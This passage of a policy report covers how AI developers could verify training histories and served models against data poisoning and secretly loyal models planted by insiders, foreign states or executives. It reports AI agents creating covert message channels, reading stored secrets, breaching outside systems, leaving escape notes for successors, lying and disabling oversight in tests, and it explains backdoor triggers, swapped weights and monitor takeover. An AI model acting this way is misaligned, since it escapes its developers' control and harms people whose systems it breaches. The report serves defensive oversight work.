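These successes came from attacks in which the poisoned examples resemble the behaviour they cause. Banerjee and Aarne describe newer attacks without this resemblance. In one, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears anywhere in the data, because the model arrives at both by generalising. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting either kind, so a firm that searches its data and finds nothing may still have a poisoned model.

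Records also help by showing where each example came from. A model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait, but the effect depends on the two models sharing a base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want firms to record which model generated each synthetic example. A verifier could then set aside all examples from a suspect model without having to recognise what is wrong with the examples. She would also have to ask about that model's history, because a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors through the text it writes for them.

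Timing also favours the firm. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This holds against an insider only if the dataset cannot change after that choice, which a commitment ensures. If the firm keeps the data, it can use next year's tools to re-examine examples that look harmless to this year's. A fixed retention period may suit privacy requirements but would limit this re-examination, so post-training data probably deserves a longer period than text from the public web.

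Finally, the signed records connect each batch of data to the people who supplied and approved it. This may deter an insider with a career to lose, since someone could find the poisoned examples years later with a name attached. The approver may have been deceived, or the data may have come from a contractor, so investigators would mainly use the name to decide whom to talk to first. The name may also help them work out whom a hidden loyalty was meant to favour. There are far fewer people and governments for whom an insider might plausibly plant a loyalty than there are things that could be wrong with a model.

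### Plans A and B

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on catastrophic data poisoning, describes what a firm's defenders could achieve with and without these records. Under Plan A, the firm prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model, audits the trained model, and tracks all its training data in a way that nobody can tamper with. The firm can then filter the data before training, use it to guide the audit afterwards, or both. Plan B keeps the audits and the protection against swaps but has no record of the data. (Under Plan C, which he suspects describes frontier developers today, swaps are possible too.)

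Davidson expects defenders to have a strong advantage under Plan A. He also thinks firms will more likely than not have adopted it by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, which he places at the point when AI systems match human experts at AI research. He reasons that such systems could help build the tracking. He is pessimistic about Plan B, which he expects to be insufficient in the end and would accept only as a stopgap. He would still give it about 55% of new research effort, compared with 40% for Plan A, because firms would probably be relying on Plan B if superhuman AI arrived within a few years.

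Without the data, defenders need other advantages. Davidson suggests letting them act last, with more computing power than the attacker. For example, they might plant several passwords of their own in the model and then train them out, hoping this also removes the attacker's unknown password. He also suggests testing for a particular suspected loyalty, or monitoring the model closely in use to limit the damage from a hidden one. These are research proposals, and he presents the whole note as rough and tentative. He also says that query-only audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, which already looks optimistic.

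Davidson's confidence in Plan A depends on firms building the tracking before they need it. A loyalty planted this year in a model that writes training data for the next one would predate the records. Davidson himself says that if research shows defenders can win only when the firm has recorded all the training data, developers may have to start on the infrastructure well in advance.

An insider might get around Plan A by testing poisoned examples against the firm's filter until some pass, so Davidson would restrict knowledge of how the filter works. An insider with access to the half-trained model might also use it to design poisoned data that looks harmless. Davidson would therefore admit data created during training only after someone has traced and vetted its source. For reinforcement learning, a developer would have to automate most of that vetting.

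## Whether the approved checkpoint is the one in service

Plans A and B both assume that nobody can swap the model once the firm has audited it. Davidson suspects that frontier developers can't yet guarantee this, and he calls that situation Plan C. An attacker would then have little reason to poison the training data. Davidson thinks the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI would probably be to fine-tune or prompt a separate copy to be loyal, then put that unaudited copy in place of a widely used model. He gives Plan C only about 5% of new research effort, because he regards it as a pure security problem that machine-learning research can't solve.

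Dave Banerjee, Aarne's co-author, was more hopeful in 2026. He expected developers to have controls against swaps for their public releases, and thought that ordinary security had solved most of the problem. He was less confident about internal deployments, which only the developer's staff and AI agents use.

The two disagree mainly about public releases, and both are judging from outside the companies. A developer could settle the question for its own models by publishing whether one employee can change what its servers load, and what would stop them. In February, Microsoft wrote in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that language models need integrity protection from development through deployment. In November the company was still working on cryptographic signatures to confirm a model's integrity, according to a Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор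 в 10 нейронах* (2026). That slightly favours Davidson, although Microsoft may have been improving protections it already had.

### Checks at loading and in service

When the firm approves checkpoint 1,000, it enters its hash in the firm's transparency log. Each server then checks the weights against that hash and stops if they differ, as in the prototype by Ahi and colleagues. The server has to hash the bytes that are already in its memory. If it hashes a file on the storage system and then reads the file again to load it, a storage administrator can supply the approved file the first time and a different one the second.

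This check takes little compute. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which 32 processor cores can hash in about 20 seconds, and the server does this only at startup.

After passing the check, a server may run for weeks, during which an administrator could replace the weights in its memory. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want firms to repeat the check periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an administrator can keep the approved file on the server's disk, hash it correctly whenever anyone asks, and answer users with another model. Including a fresh random number in the hash doesn't help, because the server has the approved file.

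The program that hashes the weights must also answer users' requests, and the administrator must not be able to alter it. An enclave can provide this. The chip signs a statement covering the serving program and the hash of the weights it loaded. The program also creates its encryption key inside the enclave. The equipment that distributes users' requests sends them only to servers with an attested key, so a server running a different program or different weights receives none.

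A security chip, a small separate processor on the server's main board, offers weaker protection. It records a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts and releases a stored key only if the record matches an approved one. It doesn't protect against an administrator who takes control of the machine after startup.

A firm without either could check a sample of answers. A team that doesn't run the servers copies random requests and their replies, and the verifier runs the same requests through the approved model on her own machines and compares the probabilities the two models gave each word. If an insider has swapped the model on one of 1,000 servers, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of including one handled by that server, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. She has to allow for rounding, and a narrowly altered model may give almost the same probabilities on ordinary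 requests.

Hash checks do much better against small edits. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that altering a few neurons in a finished model can plant hidden behaviour that normal testing may miss, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct edits to the weights are relatively easy to detect now looks too optimistic. But if an insider made such an edit after approval, the file's hash would change and the server would refuse to load it.

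If the insider edits the checkpoint before approval, the approved hash will match the edited file, and every server will accept that file. The firm then needs earlier records, such as the hash that the training software took at the end of the last segment. According to Help Net Security, the Microsoft researchers say that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

### Compressed, merged and split weights

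A large developer's servers rarely load the same file that the safety team approved. Engineers usually compress the weights to save memory, may merge in small add-on weights from a late fine-tune, and split the result across several GPUs. Each step changes the hash. If the firm requires the approved hash, servers running legitimately converted files will fail the check, but if it exempts converted files, an insider can replace one with a different model.

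The firm can record each conversion of a checkpoint as another step in its history, including the approved checkpoint's hash and the converted version's hash. A second machine, which the engineers who did the conversion don't control, reruns it and compares the results. If they match, the firm adds the new hash to the approved list.

Compression is the easiest step to rerun. Suppose four weights are 0.50, −1.27, 0.031 and 0.88. The software divides each by a scale of 0.01 and rounds to get 50, −127, 3 and 88, each of which fits in one byte. Multiplying back gives the original weights, except that 0.031 becomes 0.03. Rounding one weight at a time involves none of the long sums that make training hard to repeat exactly, so the verifier should get identical bytes. Reading 4 terabytes of original weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes about seven minutes.

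Some compression methods choose the scales by running the model on sample text, which brings back the small differences. If the firm records the chosen scales as an input, the rounding that follows will repeat exactly. Compression can still change the model's behaviour, and an insider involved in training might even prepare a checkpoint that behaves well until the firm compresses it. The safety team should therefore test the version that the servers will load.

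Merging takes a little more care. If *W* is an original weight matrix and *A* and *B* are the small matrices that a LoRA fine-tune adds to it, the merged matrix is

W′ = W + B·A

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. The two add-on matrices, *B* with 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows, contain 128,000 in total. Each entry of the merged matrix *W′* is the old entry plus a sum of 16 products, so the verifier gets the same bytes if the software always adds the products in the same order and at the same precision. The record must include the hashes of *W*, *A* and *B* and the version of the merging code.

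Rerunning the merge shows only that the firm merged these matrices. Add-on weights come from a separate training run, which needs its own declaration and checks. In this example they are less than 1% of the size of the matrix they modify, but they can change what the model refuses and whose instructions it follows. Some services keep add-ons separate and load different ones for different customers. The main weights then match their hash whichever add-on is in use, so the server has to check the main weights and the add-on together.

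Splitting a matrix across GPUs doesn't alter its values. If the matrix has 8,000 columns and the server has eight GPUs, each might hold 1,000 columns. The verifier cuts the approved file in the same places and hashes the pieces. If the firm puts those hashes in a Merkle tree, the software loading one GPU can check its own piece with three further hashes, without the other seven pieces.

The number of approved files grows quickly. A developer that serves one checkpoint on three kinds of chip at two levels of compression has six files to approve. Reruns can be automatic, and a person needs to step in only when one fails or when someone changes the conversion software. The developer also has to remove old files from the approved list, or an insider could bring back a retired model with a known weakness and every server would accept it.

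### Prompts, filters and routing

An answer depends on more than the model's weights. Most services add a system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before the user's message. Filters may block some questions or replies, and a router may choose which of several models answers.

Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker could replace the system prompt with one that includes the phrase that triggers a backdoor. Davidson also counts a changed prompt as a swap. In one of his scenarios, an insider puts a secret password into the system prompt or the code base, and copies of the model that receive it pass it to the copies they work with. The weights would still match the approved hash.

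Developers already change a model's behaviour while it is in service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker help with building highly capable AI, and users got no notice when this happened. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the system card (the developer's published document about the model) listed the methods as changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs) and small fine-tunes. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic soon retreated from the covert limits after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

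This was company policy, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card, so it was not tampering. But an insider with access to the same controls could weaken or redirect a model on chosen topics, and a check of the main weights might not detect the change.

Routing can send a user's request to a different model without anyone replacing the weights on a server. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. An insider who can edit routing rules could send one customer's requests to a weaker model while every server still ran weights the firm had approved.

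The firm can deal with this by approving a signed list of everything that shapes an answer.

| Part of the service | What an insider could do | What the firm should record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add an instruction or a trigger phrase | The prompt template and the program that fills it in |
| Filters | Exempt certain users or topics | The filter's weights, thresholds and exemptions |
| Routing rules | Send chosen users to another model | The rules, and which model answered each request |
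| Add-on weights and steering vectors | Change behaviour on chosen topics | A hash of each, and the conditions for using it |

These files are tiny compared with the weights, so hashing them takes almost no time, but they change much more often. Part of a prompt may also differ for every user, because the software inserts the date or the available tools, so the firm can only approve the template and the program that fills it in. If the server then logs the hash of the approved list with each answer, investigators can later work out what produced a suspicious reply.

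### The changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change. xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because xAI let users read the prompt.

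In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, the social network. xAI said that at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorized modification to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement, in which the company admits that the change circumvented its existing review process. It did not name anyone or explain how they got past the review. xAI promised three things:

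- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
- to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed

xAI does have a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub, but a published prompt is useful evidence only if it is the one in service. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI did not describe this one as an unauthorized edit. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that a line xAI quoted as part of the faulty prompt did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't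 reveal its system prompt*, he called the company's manual process for publishing them inadequate and suggested updating the collection automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. A server that hashed each prompt as it used it, and logged the hash, would also let outsiders detect a mismatch.

The May statement gives some support to Davidson's description of Plan C. It shows that in May 2025, someone at a leading developer could change the prompt of a widely used model without review. It doesn't show whether anyone at xAI could have replaced the weights, because changing a few lines of text is much easier than preparing and loading a different model. Other developers may also have had better controls. Users spotted both changes because the results were clumsy. They would have been far less likely to notice a prompt that made Grok slightly favor one company's products.

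### Models that only staff use

Banerjee's doubts about internal deployments are understandable. A public release normally goes through formal approval, and many users then see the model's answers. Inside the firm, a researcher may load an experimental checkpoint for an afternoon and delete it the next day. Requiring two signatures each time would stall research.

Yet an insider may gain more from swapping an internal model than a public one. Davidson worries most about a scenario in which AI systems do nearly all of a developer's AI research, and a secretly loyal one tampers with the work so that its successors share its loyalty. The insider would only have to replace the model behind the staff's coding agents. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft also warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could expose internally developed models.

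The firm could base its checks on what a model is allowed to do. An experimental checkpoint could run without approval on an isolated machine. An agent would receive a password for the training code, datasets or logs only after its server attested that it was running an approved model with an approved prompt. The passwords would expire after about an hour, so a model swapped in later would soon lose access. If researchers loaded 2,000 checkpoints in a week and used ten of them to run agents that could change important files, the firm would need to approve only those ten.

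Models that filter training data, score other models' answers or watch for suspicious behaviour need the same check, even if they can't edit anything. Davidson points out that an attacker who knows a backdoor's password could use it to take over monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A developer could similarly have a competitor's model review its own agents' changes to the training code, if it is willing to share that code.

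## When insiders control the verifier

All the methods described so far depend on people at the developer, who ultimately report to its chief executive. A competitor's model might flag a bad change to the training code, but someone at the developer decides whether to act on the flag. A signed record depends on whoever holds the key, and an enclave's report depends on whoever approves the measurement. For replay, someone chooses which segments to rerun and reads the results. Someone also has to confirm that a cryptographic proof covers the declared procedure.

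An insider with enough authority can bypass verification without attacking the technology. A chief technology officer who wants to release a tampered checkpoint can ask the key holder to sign it, give the job to someone more willing, or exempt the release from the usual checks. These are ordinary management powers, so colleagues may not find their use unusual.

### Approval by k of n people

Firms usually guard against a corrupt approver by requiring several approvals. The firm names *n* people, gives each a signing key, and sets the release gate to accept a checkpoint only if at least *k* of them have signed its hash. If the rule is three of five, two approvers can be away without delaying a release.

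This works well against an insider who cannot choose the approvers. Suppose each of the five would agree to an improper request with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that at least three would agree is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

compared with 10% for a single approver.

The protection disappears if one executive can appoint and dismiss all five approvers, keeping those who agree and replacing those who refuse. An executive who picked replacements at random would have to ask about 30 people to find three, and one of them would probably reveal the request. But executives know their staff, and one who can pick people with an even chance of agreeing needs to ask only about six. The approvers' answers are also not independent, because all five depend on the same person for pay and promotion. Requiring all five signatures doesn't help against someone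 who can replace everyone, and it lets any one approver block every release.

The firm therefore has to control changes to the list of keys as tightly as it controls releases. It can require *k* of the current approvers to sign the addition of a new one, and delay the change for two weeks so that the board and the log's outside witnesses can see it before it takes effect. The executive can still dismiss an approver, but can't fill the vacancy alone. After three dismissals, nobody can release anything, which a company with products to ship will find hard to hide.

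It also helps if different bodies appoint the approvers. Management could name two, while the board's audit committee, an audit firm and a university name one each. With a threshold of three, management would always need a signature from someone it did not choose.

### Why executives may be the main worry

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny. They expect the danger to grow if AI suddenly becomes much more capable, because the people in charge could face unprecedented temptation or pressure to make a powerful system serve them. A chief executive with secretly loyal AI agents could use them to sway public debate or government policy.

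Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron have been cited as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a poisoned model, because its cars ran software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A model with a hidden loyalty could likewise behave well whenever it appeared to be under evaluation.

Approvers may also fail to recognize an improper request from an executive. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news organisations and social media platforms already enforce editorial lines, which makes it harder to tell a company's standards from loyalty to its leaders. For example, an instruction to make the model "fair to the company" could be a request for either.

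For now, an executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would probably need help from several engineers, any of whom might refuse or report it. As AI agents take over more of the research, the executive will need fewer people. However, Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers, so a firm that guarded only against its own leadership would neglect the most likely threat. Many measures help against both, since a spy who controls an executive's account has the same powers as the executive.

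### Advantages that defenders keep

Even a chief executive has to tell a person or an AI agent what to do. Instructions to an agent have to be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to produce the loyalty the executive wants. Reading those instructions is much easier than judging whether an agent's thousands of code changes are legitimate. A firm could log every request people make to agents and send the log somewhere the executive cannot edit it.

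The attacker will also want to know whether the loyalty took hold, but any test that shows this would also show it to a defender who discovered or guessed the test. Developers keep training their models after release, which may wear the loyalty away, so the attacker has to make it resistant or plant it again. Every new attempt creates more records and involves more approvals.

Discovering the tampering can also end the threat from the insider responsible, because the firm can dismiss them and the authorities can prosecute them. Accidental flaws, by contrast, may reappear in the next training run whoever is in charge. A rival developer's model is unlikely to share the same loyalty unless the attacker has penetrated both firms or the rival trained on the first model's output.

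These advantages are considerable, but most of them require that someone the executive cannot silence read the evidence. If the executive runs the investigation, they may just fire whoever finds the loyalty.

### How financial auditors deal with override

Accountants have worked on this problem for much longer. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud in company audits, states that managers are uniquely able to commit fraud because they can override controls that otherwise seem to work. The international equivalent, IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk at every client, whatever they think of the managers. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

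An AI developer's verifier could adopt the same presumption. If every review assumes an executive might have waived the controls, reviewers can check without first accusing anyone.

Both standards require auditors to do three things about override:

- They test journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, and pay special attention to those at the end of a period.
- They compare last year's estimates with what actually happened, to see whether managers' judgments lean in a convenient direction.
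- They examine whether large, unusual transactions have a real business purpose.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to include some unpredictability in what they check, and to get evidence that the list of journal entries is complete before choosing which to test. The PCAOB standard notes that suspicious entries may use seldom-used accounts, come from people who don't normally make entries, or carry little explanation. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* adds that auditors should corroborate managers' explanations on important matters, for example by asking third parties or consulting independent documents.

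Most of these procedures have a plausible counterpart in a training run.

| What financial auditors do | What a verifier of a training run could do |
|---|---|
| Test late and unusual journal entries | Replay late segments, emergency fixes and jobs started by someone who doesn't normally start them |
| Check that the list of entries is complete | Compare the declared runs with the record of all chip time |
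| Compare past estimates with results | Review the filter settings, replay tolerances and exemptions that staff approved for the last model |
| Ask why an unusual transaction took place | Ask why a fine-tune ran outside the normal process |
| Count cash or stock without warning | Hash the model on a randomly chosen server without warning |
| Ask banks and customers to confirm | Ask the cloud provider, data contractors and log witnesses for their own records |

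A verifier with hashes and signatures can authenticate every record automatically, which is one advantage it has over a financial auditor. According to AS 2401, audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and auditors are not trained to do it.

The comparison with financial auditing fails because a harmful change to training data can be very small. Financial auditors look for misstatements large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its training text. The same share of $10 billion in revenue is $16,000, which an auditor would normally ignore. Sampling designed to catch large frauds will miss changes this small.

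Money also passes through banks, customers and suppliers, whose records an executive does not control, whereas much of a training run leaves no trace outside the firm unless the firm arranges for one. Financial auditors in the US have legal duties, including reporting some illegal acts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, while an AI developer's auditor may have only the rights its contract gives it.

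Financial auditing doesn't solve the insider problem even for financial records. The IAASB accepts that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees. The PCAOB warns that people who collude can present a competent auditor with persuasive but false evidence. Auditors also don't always follow the procedures. PCAOB staff still find many deficiencies in how auditors examine journal entries, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Puts Spotlight on Journal Entries in Latest 'Audit Focus'*.

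### AI agents as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems much as it treats staff. The usual definition of insider risk requires only authorized access and harmful actions, whether or not the harm is deliberate, so an AI agent can meet it. But most official rules define an insider as a person, so programmes built on those rules may not cover agents.

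In research settings, AI models have covertly raised their own permissions, lied about their actions and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to normal use. They recommend testing agents in the kind of environment where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour will lead to an agent losing its access.

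Requiring *k* of *n* approvals gives less protection when the approvers are copies of one model, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, and a loyalty planted in the model is present in every copy. The release gate should count all agents built on the same base model as one approver. It should also require at least one human signature from outside the training team, since an agent may have reasons, or a planted tendency, to favor its successor's release.

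An AI agent is easier to watch than an employee in some ways, because the firm can record everything it reads and writes. The firm can also stop it at any moment. But the threat of prosecution, which deters some human insiders, may not deter a model.

The records may also be incomplete if agents find channels the firm doesn't know about. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* cites a Reuters report that a model inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

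### The secrets that agents read at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A stored secret is a password or key that software fetches when it needs one, and anyone who reads it can usually use it.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized messaging system, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The agents had turned Artifactory, which stores software packages, into a message board. On 27 June a security alert flagged related activity, but the responders decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its response to the early signs was inadequate.

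After an incident on 4 July, OpenAI cleared the message board, fixed the flaw the agents were exploiting and resumed training. Two days later, the agents rebuilt the board by a completely different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The company began revoking the affected credentials on 19 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

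If a developer kept the key that signs its training records in a store like this, an agent that read the key could sign a false record that would pass every signature check. Keeping the key in a hardware security module prevents theft, but an agent with an administrator's permissions might still be able to use the module to sign something. For the most important approvals, each approver should have to press a button on a physical token. The token should show the hash on its own screen, because an agent that controls the approver's laptop can display one hash and submit another.

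After a key is stolen, the firm also has to decide which old signatures to trust, and a witnessed log helps with this. If outside witnesses co-signed the log's state on 3 July, nobody can use a key stolen on 4 July to insert an entry into the part they signed. Only later entries become doubtful. In the running example's 100-day run, a break-in lasting from 4 to 19 July would cast doubt on about 150 segments. Replaying them all would cost $15 million, compared with $100 million for the whole run. If the firm had to distrust signatures going back to late May, about half the run would be in doubt.

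OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. For training records, this means no single set of passwords should give access to all of the training machines, the signing system and the log.

The incident also shows how a firm can shape what its verifier learns. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis covered the period of many key events, but not the warnings in May and June or the incident on 4 July. OpenAI may have had good reasons to limit the scope, and it described the earlier signs itself, but the public must rely mostly on the company's account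 of what it knew and when during those weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports a wider review with outside advisers, which OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw.

A firm that hires a verifier for a training run could avoid this difficulty by agreeing in advance that the verifier may widen the investigation whenever the evidence points beyond that run.

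### Keys and copies outside the firm

An approver from an audit firm or a university doesn't depend on the chief executive for a job, but adds protection only by checking what they sign. The developer should give its outside approvers a short list of conditions and enough access to check them. The conditions could include a complete chain of records, a successful replay of the post-training segments and no unexplained exceptions. An audit firm that relies on one developer for most of its income is only slightly more independent than an employee.

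Executives can also destroy evidence. To guard against this, the firm can deposit copies of the pre-training text and the post-training checkpoints with an auditor as the run proceeds. In the running example, these take up about 650 terabytes, which would cost about $13,000 a month to store at $20 a terabyte per month. A later investigator could then search the data and examine the weights without asking the firm's permission. The teams that succeeded in the hidden-objective exercise described earlier had that kind of access.

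The drawback is that a second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target. The firm can encrypt the deposit and divide the key, using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The software picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

f(x) = 7 + 4x  (modulo 11)

The three holders receive f(1) = 0, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 8. Any two of them can find the line through their points and calculate f(0) = 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Real keys are far larger numbers, and a threshold of *k* holders needs a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 instead of a line.

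The board's audit committee, the auditor and an outside law firm could each hold a share, with none going to the chief executive. The auditor also has to check that the encrypted file contains the right model, because the developer could otherwise deposit the weights of an untampered one. The auditor should hash the weights on its own machine, compare the hash with the one in the log, and watch the encryption.

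Who should hold the deposit depends on whom the firm fears. A government laboratory has no reason to protect a corrupt chief executive, but it may be the wrong custodian if the threat is the government. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make this argument about federal oversight in the United States, where the agencies able to look for secret loyalties sit inside the executive branch, which also has the means and the motive to have such loyalties planted. They want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models the government uses.

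### Warnings from staff

In late September 2026, the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by DT Next, that OpenAI's leaders had set aside security warnings. Months before the agents' attacks, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the workers, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. Employees described this as part of a pattern in which managers dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly.

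OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company is committed to safety and takes security concerns seriously. He pointed to its internal channels for reporting safety issues and said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster".

The newspaper had seen the emails, so its account is stronger than hearsay, though the employees spoke anonymously and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Nobody in the report alleges that anyone tampered with a model. The account is relevant because the people who received the warnings were also responsible for the release schedule. A safety team that reported a failed replay a week before a launch could likewise be reporting it to the people responsible for the launch date.

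The standard remedy is for the verifier to report to the board. For this to work, a committee of directors with no management role has to appoint the head of verification, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. The committee should also reserve computing time for replays before the run begins, since an executive could otherwise block them by giving the chips to another project. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee before they issue their audit report.

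A board can have less power than it appears to. OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A verifier therefore needs a way to report serious findings outside the firm, and protection for doing so. When fraud makes it doubtful that auditors can continue, IAASB standards require them to consider withdrawing and to determine whether they must tell the authorities.

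The staff need the same protection, because one of them may be the only person who knows about a tampered segment. Replay makes their information unusually valuable. A random sample of segments may well miss the altered one, but if an engineer tells the verifier to check segment 990, a single replay costing about $100,000 will probably show whether it was altered.

A replay that matches the record would also help to clear someone a colleague has accused maliciously or by mistake. The engineer making the accusation need only name an entry in the log, without taking confidential files out of the building. That would remove one of the usual grounds for punishing whistleblowers.

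### What auditors have been promised

Outside scrutiny of AI developers is growing, mostly through voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

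Neither promise is a check on training history. An embedded evaluator who sees only finished models cannot tell which run produced them. "Internal controls" could include signed training records, but the phrase could equally mean spending limits and staff vetting.

The law requires little more. According to Transformer, from January 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether those plans are adequate. If a company's plan made no commitments about training records, the auditor would have nothing to check on that subject. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but neither sets a minimum standard for those practices.

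The most detailed proposal for going further is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor gets on training | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own statements about its training processes | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Samples of training logs, some training data, records of how the company used its chips | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
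| 3 | All the training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence such as a "proof of training" | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume significant investment begins soon. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A level 2 auditor would confirm that the model in service matches the one under audit, which covers the service link. But the auditor would assume the company is not actively deceiving anyone and would not expect to detect an undisclosed training run. The levels they recommend for now therefore stop just short of verifying a training history.

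Level 3, at which someone other than the developer would pay the auditor, would probably catch a lone engineer who trained a model on undeclared material. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss several parties acting together, or deception that compromised the monitoring equipment, and an executive could organise either. Only level 4 aims to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. It would add several independently chosen audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers who disclose unaccounted-for computing power.

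Even before these levels become practical, a developer could commit in its safety plan to logging every training segment with outside witnesses and replaying all of post-training. From 2028, Illinois's auditors would then have to check whether it had done so.
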